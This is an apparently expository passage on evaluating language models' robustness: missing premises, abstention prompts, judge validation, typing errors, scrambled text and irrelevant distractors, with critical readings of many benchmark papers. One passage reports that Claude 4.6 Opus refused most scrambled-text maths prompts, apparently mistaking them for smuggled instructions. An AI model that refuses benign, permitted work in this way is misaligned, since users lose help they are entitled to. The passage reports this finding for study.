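The ranking is hardest to defend where a stated assumption is more useful than a question. If someone asks how long a 300-kilometre motorway drive will take, "about three hours at 100 kilometres an hour" helps them more than asking how fast they drive. Suppose answering a question takes the user one minute, while a wrong assumption takes five minutes to correct and happens one time in ten. Making the assumption then takes up half a minute of the user's time on average. For the dog's prednisone, a wrong assumption would do far more harm. A test that mixes the two kinds of problem could label each problem with the response its writer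 thinks best.

A good reply may also fit several categories, for example "9d metres, so 540 if the sprints are 60 metres. How long are they?" Tong and colleagues assign each response to a single category, so anyone using the scale needs a rule for replies like this, such as choosing the highest category that applies.

A response can fit a category and still be wrong. "12d metres" would score 75 as a conditional answer, even though the formula is incorrect. A program can check a formula by substituting the deleted value, which should give the clean twin's answer. It should also try a second value, because a wrong formula such as "d + 480" also gives 540 when d is 60. If the response is a question, it needs a separate check of whether the reply would make the problem solvable.

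Tong and colleagues break down the results of 11 model configurations on this scale by type of edit, but the breakdown doesn't reconcile with the totals, so it isn't a reliable basis for deciding which kind of missing premise is hardest. The totals can't be averages of the figures by type, because GPT-5's total is 20.07 while its six figures by type range from 0.09 to 11.50. They can't be sums either, because the figures by type add up to between 23 and 27 for every configuration, while the totals range from 4.11 to 20.07.

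### What happens when the prompt offers a way out

Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on answerable problems only. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable school word problems, the resulting model scored 8.84 on the five-category scale and 74.11 on a yes/no scale.

The two scores come from different prompts as well as different marking rules. For the yes/no version, the researchers added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Most of the rise to 74% must come from the model responding differently to that instruction, because the change in marking can't account for it. A score of 8.84 means that at most 18% of the original responses abstained or did better, since each of those earned at least 50 points. Even if the yes/no marking had also accepted stated assumptions, no more than about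 35% could have passed.

The choice of scale can also change which method scores higher. On the same problems, a version trained to say "I don't know" scores 95.23 on the yes/no scale, compared with 91.30 for Tong and colleagues' own method, but only 45.74 on the other scale, compared with 51.50.

Giving models the option to abstain can lower their accuracy on answerable problems. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions. Adding "Unknown" as a third option cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect. On four-option multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

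When Ling and colleagues took the option away again, the models got about 66% of the declined questions right. They conclude that the abstentions reflect bias rather than inability. That seems only partly right, because guessing alone would get 50%. If a model either knows the answer or tosses a coin, 66% means that it knew about a third of them:

share known = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate) = (66 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 32%

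"Unknown" was an honest reply to the other two thirds. A separate classifier gave a similar result, finding the correct conclusion in the chain of thought for 40.6% of the declined questions.

The wording of the prompt can also affect how often a model rejects flawed questions. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" in one test condition and an instruction to abstain if none of the choices is correct in another. The second instruction reveals that the question may be defective. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 40 flawed problems about beams and disks. The model rejected 39 of them when the prompt stated a limit and 19 when it contained a note instead. It rejected 20 problems only when the prompt stated the limit, and none only when it contained the note (p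 ≈ 0.000002).

A tester should run both the clean and the underspecified problems with and without telling the model that it may decline. Results without this offer are closer to ordinary use, since few people make it. Results with it show whether the model can identify the gap when prompted, and the clean problems show how many good answers are lost because of the offer.

### Checking the model judge

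Sorting thousands of free-form responses by hand is slow, so most researchers use a language model as the judge. Tong and colleagues used GPT-5. Three human experts labelled a sample of the responses and agreed with the judge on about 98% of GPT-5's and 95% of Qwen3-235B's.

Those percentages look high partly because most responses fall into one category. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-235B scored 6.75 on the benchmark, so at least 73% of its responses scored 0. A judge that called every response a silent invention would agree with people on most of them. GPT-5 also judged its own responses in one of the two samples. Neither sample came from the models that Tong and colleagues had trained with a GPT-based judge, which are the most likely to have learned phrasings that it scores highly.

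Overall accuracy can hide the kind of error that matters. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three judges with human labels, and all three were 88 or 89% accurate. But Llama 3.1 8B found 83% of the abstentions, GPT-4o 77% and Llama 3.3 70B only 75%. Missed abstentions pull down the reported rate. For example, suppose a judge finds 80% of abstentions and mistakes 5% of ordinary answers for abstentions. If a model really abstains half the time, the judge reports 42.5%. A tester who knows both error rates can undo this:

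true rate = (reported rate − false alarms) / (abstentions found − false alarms) = (42.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 50%

The correction works only if the error rates hold for the model being tested. A judge may catch a blunt "I don't know" but miss a caveat in the last line, which would disadvantage models that leave their caveats to the end.

Reasonable steps for validating a judge are:

1. Draw responses from every model and from both clean and damaged problems, with extra examples of the rare categories. Kirichenko and colleagues sampled 300 in a similar way.
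2. Have at least two people label each response without seeing the judge's verdict, and measure how far they agree beyond chance. Gu and colleagues' five annotators reached a kappa above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
3. Adjust the judge's instructions on half the sample and measure its errors on the other half.
4. Publish the errors for each category, and weight them by how common the categories are in the real test.

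Kirichenko and colleagues' test half contains only 150 examples. Their figures imply that about 60 of these are abstentions, so the 83% recall could be off by nearly 10 points in either direction.

The judge's instructions can also bias its scores. Kirichenko and colleagues' prompt includes the label saying whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. Gu and colleagues' detection prompt states that the question lacks necessary information. With this kind of hint, a judge may read a vague remark as a sign that the model noticed the problem. Their judges still agreed with people on about 96% of responses, but the annotators followed guidelines consistent with the judge's prompts, so they may have done the same. Removing the hint and running the judge on responses to the clean twins would be a stronger check.

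### Right answers without the right information

Problems with recoverable gaps have a correct final answer, but checking that answer is not enough to score them, because a model may reach it by guessing a conventional value. In the sprint problem with only a session total, a model that ignores the total and assumes 60-metre sprints still answers 540.

To measure how often this happens, a tester can delete the clue as well and count how often the model still gives the original answer. Suppose the model is right on 70% of the problems with the clue and still gives the original answer on 40% without it. By the formula for guessing, it used the clue on an estimated (70 − 40)/(100 − 40), or half, of the problems. The estimate is rough because a model may guess less often when it has a clue.

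Changing the numbers is a more direct solution. If the text gives 171 metres per session, the answer for three sessions is 513 metres, and a model that assumes 60-metre sprints gets it wrong.

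## Testing with typing errors, scrambled text and altered layout

When surface noise lowers a model's accuracy, the model may have misread the text, or it may have read it correctly and then reasoned badly. Some noise that looks harmless also changes the problem.

### How a misspelling reaches the model

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, and the language model receives a number for each token rather than the letters themselves. A common word such as "sprint" may be a single token, while "spirnt" isn't on the list and might become "sp", "ir" and "nt". Where a human reader sees two letters in the wrong order, the model gets an unfamiliar sequence of three tokens in place of a familiar one, and has to infer from the context that they stand for the same word.

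Models partly learn to treat the same text alike when it is split into different pieces. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the effect of splitting by leaving the text unchanged but dividing it in unusual places, for example by entering "probable" as "prob" and "able". They tracked OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, through its training. In most layers, the internal representation of the resplit prompt moved closer to that of the ordinary prompt during training, and the same happened with typing errors. But the difference never disappeared, and it grew in the final layer. Splitting the text differently made the model fail some easy problems and solve a few that it otherwise missed.

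Typing errors change the letters as well as the token boundaries. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with three kinds of noise. They replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swapped two adjacent letters, or inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know". The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K when noise affects 10% of the words.

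| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |

Fillers lengthen the prompt but leave the original words intact, and they did almost no harm. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from broken words rather than extra length, but their direct check supports this only weakly. They padded prompts with neutral words to match the token counts of the misspelt ones. Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.2% of the padded problems and 64.2% of those with keyboard errors, a difference that could easily be chance on 500 problems. With swapped letters it solved 68.2%, barely below its clean score of 69.4%, although the same kind of noise at the same rate had lowered its score by 28 points in the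 main experiment.

They also looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. The broken pieces often received disproportionate attention. When the researchers suppressed this extra attention, accuracy fell by up to 31 points, apparently because the model was using the pieces to work out what the word should have been. In another experiment, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the internal representations of the correct tokens, which recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Correcting the attention as well recovered 71%, but correcting the attention alone lowered accuracy further. The experiment used 100 problems per model, and the results for the other three models were much less clear.

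Breaking a word into pieces isn't always harmful. Simulated scanning errors, which replace a character with a similar-looking one, broke up words more than swapped letters did. Yet Llama 3.3 70B solved 91% of the GSM8K problems with scanning errors, against 79% with swapped letters and 95% with clean text. It solved 93% when the researchers replaced words with others that sound the same, as a speech recogniser might. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model has often seen the pieces left by scanning errors. These were small tests of 100 problems with artificial errors. Real scans also lose columns and table borders, and real transcripts lack reliable punctuation, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle either.

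### When the error lands on a number

Some of the accuracy that models lose on text with swapped characters comes from changes to the problem itself, not from trouble reading the text. For example, a swap can turn 48 into 84. The answer key is still based on 48, so a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit.

Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the meaning, but they also report how much it matters whether the noise hits a number. Of the GSM8K problems that a model had solved in the clean version, it got 77% wrong after a swap if the noise had hit a number and 33% wrong if it had not. The 33% figure is still high, but it is a better estimate of how misspelt words affect these small models than the averages in the table, which combine both cases.

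The same objection applies to a more controlled test. Zhu and colleagues took school problems with an irrelevant sentence added and swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an irrelevant passage of the same length. Scores fell by 21 points when the errors were in the needed part and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant passage. They conclude that errors do harm when they affect information that the model can't find elsewhere in the prompt. That is plausible, but the part needed for the solution also contains the numbers that determine the answer.

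Misspelt words reduce accuracy less in larger models. Keyboard errors lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on GSM8K by one point in one sample of 100 problems and by five in another. The literature review in *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) describes conflicting earlier results. In 2024, Singh and colleagues found that models were surprisingly robust to spelling and scanning errors, while Gan and colleagues found that single-character errors substantially reduced accuracy in mathematics. Both findings can be right, because Gan and colleagues used adversarial errors, which are chosen to do harm. Searching for the most damaging error measures the worst case, while random errors measure something closer to the average.

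Changes to a prompt's format can affect performance as much as spelling errors do. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite a 2026 study by Bogavelli and colleagues in which changes to formatting or word order lowered performance by up to 40 percentage points, and smaller models were sometimes more consistent than larger ones. The clean version of a test prompt therefore needs the same formatting as the damaged version.

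Most of this work is in English. In a Chinese test, Zhu and colleagues replaced characters with their neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, and Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 94% to 64%. Chinese typists don't make that mistake, because they usually enter a pronunciation and choose from a list. They are more likely to pick a wrong character with the same sound. The READIN benchmark covers such mistakes along with speech-recognition errors, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), which tests the corresponding errors in Japanese.

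### How an early mistake carries through

If a model reads "60 metres" in the sprint problem as "6 metres", it will answer 54 even though every later step is correct. A long chain of thought gives the model more chances to notice the mistake, but it also adds more steps that depend on the misread number.

Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. In some versions, one intermediate result was wrong. For example, one partial solution added 42 and 14 buttons to get 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved that number and answered 27 instead of 28. Average accuracy fell from 96% with correct beginnings to 78% with faulty ones. Small models accounted for most of the drop. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39% and Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no drop. In one case, Gemini pointed out the wrong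 figure, called it a typo and recalculated.

These planted errors are easier to catch than a misreading. Redoing the addition shows that 42 + 14 is not 54. If a chain of reasoning begins by misreading the prompt as "each sprint is 6 metres", the arithmetic that follows is consistent, and the model has to reread the prompt to find the mistake. If the typing error is in the prompt itself, the chain may match the prompt, and rereading won't reveal a mistake.

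A theoretical paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, tries to settle how a change in the input spreads. It treats the chain as a repeated calculation in which each step takes the previous internal state and the prompt and produces a new state. Let δ be the change in the prompt, expressed as a vector, and ε_k the resulting change in the state after step k. The main assumption is that

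‖ε_k‖ ≤ γ‖ε_(k−1)‖ + C‖δ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a vector. Each step passes on at most a fraction γ of the existing disturbance and adds at most C times the change in the prompt, which the model can still see. If γ is below 1, the disturbance can never exceed C‖δ‖/(1 − γ), however long the chain.

Wang and colleagues' bound shows only that, under their assumption, a small disturbance can't grow without limit. It doesn't support their two conclusions, that more steps reduce the effect of the change and that even infinitely many can't remove it. Both chains in their set-up start from the same blank state, so the disturbance is at most C‖δ‖ after the first step, and the bound then rises. With γ = 0.5 and C‖δ‖ = 1, it goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. A limit above zero doesn't show that the effect itself stays above zero, because an upper bound only restricts how large the effect can be.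 Knowing that the disturbance is bounded is also of little use in arithmetic, where misreading one digit is enough to make the answer wrong.

Their experiments vary the wording of the instructions rather than the spelling. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they measured how much a model's answers differed from one prompt to another, with 0 meaning identical answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.37, and a version trained to imitate a reasoning model's long chains scored 0.16. The second model was also correct more often (65% against 46%), which by itself makes answers more alike.

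Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for typing errors. They tested GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks with reasoning switched off and with it set to high. Its accuracy on unaltered problems was about 91% either way, but keyboard errors lowered it by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. The researchers suggest that the longer chain carries an early misreading through more steps. However, they used only 100 problems per benchmark. In another of their comparisons of that size, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 50% when they added keyboard errors, which gives some idea of how much such figures can vary by chance. The result needs a larger test that leaves the numbers in the problems unchanged.

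### Text that the model has to decode

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* goes much further than misspelling. Golikov and colleagues applied 13 transformations to the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025, keeping them reversible and explaining the rule in the prompt. They fall into four groups:

- **Substitutions.** The text puts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swaps words for their opposites with a key that explains them, or wraps words in meaningless notation, so that "prime" might become "3(prime)".
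- **Mixing.** The prompt alternates two problems by line, by word or by single character, and asks for the solution to one of them.
- **Reversal.** The sentences, the words or the letters within each word run backwards.
- **Grids.** The text zigzags between rows, runs around the edge of a rectangle, or winds through a grid horizontally or vertically.

The paper tested eight models. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average across the transformations and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open reasoning models lost far more, Qwen3-30B 47% and Nemotron-7B 53% (the abstract gives 54% as the largest average loss). The substitutions did little harm to any model. The open models had the most trouble with reversals, grids and transformations that split words into single characters. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored zero when two problems alternated character by character.

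Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, close to the weakest open model, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions, but they could observe only the refusals, not the filters. The prompts also have an unusual format, with a numbered "protocol" and capitalised labels for the rule and the transformed input. Running the same problems with plainer instructions would show whether the scrambling or the format triggers the refusals. Until then, the 52% loss is weak evidence of how well Claude reasons.

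The two winding grids contain exactly the same characters and differ only in direction. "James runs 3 sprints" would look like this, with dots for spaces:

```
Horizontal    Vertical

JAMES         JUNRI
SNUR.         ARSPN
.3.SP         M..ST
STNIR         ES3.S
```

In the horizontal version, rows alternate between ordinary and reversed text. In the vertical version, the text runs down the first column, up the second and so on, so no row contains a recognisable piece of the message. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with horizontal grids and 65% with vertical ones, while Qwen3-30B fell from 16% to about 1%. Golikov and colleagues attribute this to training on text that runs from left to right. Tokenization probably contributes too, because a tokenizer works along the rows. It can find whole words such as "JAMES" in the horizontal grid, but in the vertical grid it joins unrelated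 letters.

The weaker models often wrote long responses and still got the answer wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems without solving any. Many of those responses must have hit the 32,000-token limit, so the model might have solved a few problems with a higher limit. The limit is a weaker explanation for Qwen3-30B's failures on the vertical grids, where it averaged 13,000 tokens and solved about 1% of the problems.

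The researchers marked only the final answer, so a wrong answer may mean that the model decoded the problem incorrectly, decoded it correctly but made a mathematical error, or lost track because its chain of reasoning was too long.

### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues removed decoding from the test by giving models several undamaged, unrelated problems in one prompt, telling them to solve all of them, and scoring only the last. If work on the earlier problems didn't interfere, the number of them wouldn't affect accuracy on the last. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as more problems preceded it. The proprietary models lost less accuracy, though the researchers tested them only on prompts with one or four problems because of cost.

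Golikov and colleagues then measured attention in some of the open models as the models worked on the fourth problem. For each token of the solution, they added up the attention going to the instructions, to the three earlier problems and their solutions, and to the fourth problem, then averaged each total over the whole solution. In the middle and late layers, 10 to 16.5% of attention went to the earlier problems and solutions. They call this dilution and argue that models should be able to clear their working memory between steps.

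The drop in accuracy is a useful finding whatever its cause, because people do paste several questions into one message. The explanation is less certain. A share of 10 to 16.5% is not obviously large when the earlier problems and their solutions take up much of the text, and the paper doesn't compare the shares in right and wrong solutions. Attention to the wrong place also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In the experiments on typing errors, misspelt words in an irrelevant passage drew attention away from the problem too, but lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

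### Noise modelled on users' messages

Decoding a geometry problem written around the edge of a rectangle tests careful work on single characters, but people don't send chatbots problems in that form. A model that manages it can probably cope with a few misspellings, but a model that fails every grid can still understand "Jmaes runs 3 spirnts", because ordinary typing errors leave most of the words intact and appear in the training data. Some of the transformations resemble everyday input. Alternating two problems line by line produces something like text copied from a two-column page, and reversed sentences resemble a message whose author added the background at the end. Results on those two would be more useful for predicting ordinary use than the average over all 13.

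Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, set out to imitate real messages. They first had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, look for faults in 100 English prompts of more than 300 words that people had sent to ChatGPT. It found grammar errors in 28, badly ordered statements in 28, stray symbols in 18 and irrelevant information in 10. The researchers then turned 220 school problems into templates, from which a program generates new versions with different names and numbers. The program adds up to four kinds of noise:

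- irrelevant statements, some on the topic of the problem and some not;
- grammar errors, which include misspellings, wrong tenses, wrong prepositions and words in the wrong order;
- one to three meaningless symbols next to a character, as in "sc\*ience", but never in a number;
- a random order for all the statements except the final question.

At Level 1 of the five noise levels, each sentence has a 10% chance of a grammar error, and the sentences stay in their original order. At Level 5, the chance rises to 80%, every irrelevant statement is included, and the sentences are in random order. Symbol errors are more frequent than in the real prompts even at Level 1. A 300-character problem gets about one inserted symbol at Level 1 and six at Level 5, whereas fewer than one in five of the real prompts had any symbol errors, and those prompts were much longer.

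Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models, all from early 2025 or before. The table gives the accuracy of eight of them in per cent.

| Model | No noise | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.9 | 82.3 | 70.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3 | 68.6 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 42.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
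| Claude 3.5 | 88.0 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.6 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| o3-mini | 87.5 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The scores of the two reasoning models at the bottom barely changed. QwQ-32B had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to check the templates and revised those on which it scored below 80%. But o3-mini was not used in those checks and lost only 2.5 points. In the published examples, QwQ-32B goes through the statements one at a time, sorts out the garbled ones and checks which of them it needs.

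This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typing errors. One possible explanation is that *GSM-Noise* keeps its symbols out of the numbers, so a model that reasons for longer can usually recover the problem, whereas it can't recover the original number once a digit has been swapped. The tests also differ in their models, tasks and kind of noise, so this remains a guess.

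Scores don't always fall as the noise level rises. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B both did about ten points better at Level 5 than at Level 4, although every kind of noise is at least as frequent at Level 5. Both also improved from Level 4 to Level 5 when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a worked example in the prompt. Some of the low scores also look suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 19% of the problems without noise, while Zhu and colleagues measured 70% on GSM8K for the version trained to follow instructions. The model may be having trouble with the answer format, in which case its further drop under noise is weak evidence that it has trouble reading noisy text.

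A separate, more informative analysis adds one kind of noise at a time. Llama 3.1 70B started at 77.3%. It scored 75.9% with a grammar error in every sentence, 75.5% with the statements in random order, and 68.6% with irrelevant statements added. With symbols added, it scored 76.5% at slightly below the Level 5 rate and 66.2% at twice the Level 5 rate. For a model of this size, irrelevant statements account for more of the loss than bad spelling, grammar or ordering.

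### What to vary first

A tester with a limited budget should probably start by misspelling around 5 or 10% of the words and leaving the numbers alone. The result is close to what people send, and the correct answer stays the same. Errors in numbers should go in a separate test set with its own marking rule. The model should point out the mistake if the rest of the text reveals it; otherwise, it can only solve the problem as written.

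Layout is the next thing to test, and the best guide to which changes to try is how text reaches the system. Tests for scanned invoices should include broken columns, while those for dictated notes should include missing punctuation and confusion between words that sound alike. Ciphers are a lower priority unless the work involves handling individual characters. Published scores are a poor substitute for such tests, partly because models are updated more often than papers.

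When accuracy drops, the tester can find out whether the model misread the text by having it restore the text before solving:

1. Give the model the damaged problem and ask it to write out the corrected text, without solving it or adding anything.
2. Compare the result with the saved original. The wording may differ, but the numbers, the names and relations such as "fewer than" must match.
3. In a new conversation, ask the model to solve its own corrected text.

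Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 clean problems, and when the text is damaged it solves 70 of those 90 and no others. For 12 of the 20 it no longer solves, its corrected text contains a wrong number or relation. These are reading failures, which better mathematics wouldn't fix. For the other eight, the corrected text is right, and the model then solves seven of them. It can read and solve those seven in separate steps, but it failed when it had to do both at once. A few more runs would show whether the remaining failure was due to chance.

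Comparing the repaired text with the original matters because models sometimes change the content as well as correcting errors. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B repair misspelt passages before answering yes/no questions about them, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model had rewritten content that the questions depended on. Without the original, a tester could easily have attributed the drop to poor reasoning.

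Restoration can also look better than it is if the model has memorized a published problem and fills in a number missing from the damaged version, so this test needs new names and numbers too.

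## Testing with irrelevant, unsupported and false statements

In the *GSM-Noise* experiments, irrelevant statements lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy more than bad grammar or a random order did. A reader can usually correct a misspelt word without understanding the problem, but has to understand it to know whether an extra statement matters. A model should ignore an irrelevant statement and point out a contradiction, but it is less obvious what it should do when a statement adds a fact that nothing else in the input supports.

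### One extra sentence

GSM-IC, the 2023 test by Shi and colleagues, showed that adding one irrelevant sentence to a grade-school math problem could sharply lower language models' accuracy. Models did better when the prompt told them to ignore irrelevant information, or when the researchers sampled several solutions and took the most common answer.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) altered math word problems by adding details that seem relevant but do not change the answer. In one example, reproduced in the newsletter article *How do you check if an LLM is good at math?*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but a model that subtracts the smaller kiwis answers 185. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 76% on the original problems to 19% on the altered set,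 called GSM-NoOp, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

The blog post *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024) objected within days that people in ordinary conversation mention things for a reason, so a listener may infer that the small kiwis don't count. On that reading, the question is badly worded and 185 is a sensible answer.

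*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the objection. Mirzadeh's team had not released GSM-NoOp, so the retest used 945 new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 truly irrelevant. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop as in the original study. On the 117 clauses, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance. The choice of clauses therefore matters a great deal, and better models can't be the whole explanation for the smaller drop, since GPT-4o was the 2024 version.

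However, the filter probably removed some fair tests. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that some goods had cost €12 each the month before, but accepted one about unpaid leave that a worker took in an earlier month. Neither remark should change the answer, so a model that uses the earlier price has made a mistake. Removing every clause that one model marks as doubtful also tends to leave the clauses that other models handle easily. Filtering with a second model, which kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, gave the same result, but the two models agreed only weakly on which clauses to keep (a kappa of 0.32).

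Asking people to solve the problems would be a better filter. If nearly everyone still answers 190, the clause is a distractor. A tester can also word the clause to rule out the other reading, for example by saying that five kiwis were small but Oliver kept them all.

### Adding more distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors from 1 to 15. Their test, GSM-DC, starts from a graph of quantities, like *TreeCut*. A program picks the path that leads to the answer, then attaches further quantities. These may depend on the path, but nothing on the path depends on them, so they can't affect the answer. One of the published problems has this path:

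- The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than that, which makes 4.
- The Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 16.

The problem also gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus as the sum of the three quantities above. A solver needs neither fact. To keep the numbers small, the test uses arithmetic modulo 5, in which each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 5, so the expected answer is 1.

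Yang and colleagues gave six models 100 problems for each combination of problem length and number of distractors. On five-step problems, Grok 3 Beta scored 43% with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1's score fell from 26% to 2%.

These scores count only complete solutions, in which every equation is correct and the quantities calculated are exactly those needed for the answer. A model that also works out the number of Seafood Supermarkets, which it doesn't need, fails even if its final answer is right. More distractors create more chances to fail in this way. Even with one distractor, GPT-4.1 scored only 26%, which is very low for a five-step school problem, so the format or the marking is probably responsible for much of the difficulty. Every problem had at least one distractor, so the results include no matching problems without distractors that could separate the effect of distractors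 from that of the format or marking.

The final answers stayed relatively accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed solution format, which the models learned from five worked examples. The modular arithmetic must also help, because with only five possible answers, a guess is right about one time in five.

They also conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. They fit the error rate to a power law, proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok, they report δ ≈ 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second figure doesn't fit the scores. With δ = 0.49, going from 1 to 15 distractors would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8. Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which implies a δ of about 0.13. More distractors did lead to more faulty solutions, but the exponents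 are poor evidence that the effect is stronger in longer problems.

### Irrelevant documents and conversations

Many systems add material to the prompt, such as search results or earlier conversation. NoisyBench, the benchmark in *Lost in the Noise*, imitates this with questions from eleven existing datasets. Each question appears alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a "hard negative", which is distracting text that a language model wrote for that question. A filter removed 2.7% of the data, leaving 2,766 examples for each setting.

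The researchers tested seven models. The table shows the scores of four of them on the 2025 AIME problems (AIME25) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| AIME25 | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| AIME25 | gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
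| AIME25 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| GPQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| GPQA | gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.7 | 39.9 | 59.6 | 60.7 |

Every score fell, even when the added text had nothing to do with the question. The size of the drop depended heavily on the combination of model and task. With hard negatives added, DeepSeek-R1 lost 35 points in mathematics but only 5 in science, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more in science. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so Gemini's losses of 4 to 6 points there amount to one or two problems.

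The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports that the performance of state-of-the-art models drops by "up to 80%". That figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose average score over the eleven datasets fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and the model's score on a set of retail customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores falls from about 48 to 27, a 45% drop. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean fell by 38%.

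The paper also claims that random text is enough to make models misbehave, citing Gemini's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias. But in the paper's table, 60.5% is the score with hard negatives. Gemini scored 90% with a random document and 84% with a random chat.

### Noise that reaches an agent

An agent is a model that calls tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and acts on what they return. In *Lost in the Noise*, giving the models tools raised their scores on clean inputs, but with distractors the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The researchers suggest that agents rely on whatever text they are given, and that an early misreading affects later steps and searches.

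*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise while the agent is working. The researchers drew up categories of user noise and tool noise from logs of real interactions. Users give ambiguous, contradictory or redundant instructions, change the subject, or probe the limits of what the agent knows. Tools fail, leave out data, or return wrong, misleading or redundant results. A language model then added noise of both kinds to customer-service and other service tasks, and to questions that require searching. The researchers tuned this model's prompt to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. The kinds of noise are therefore realistic, but their severity is closer to the worst case than to typical use.

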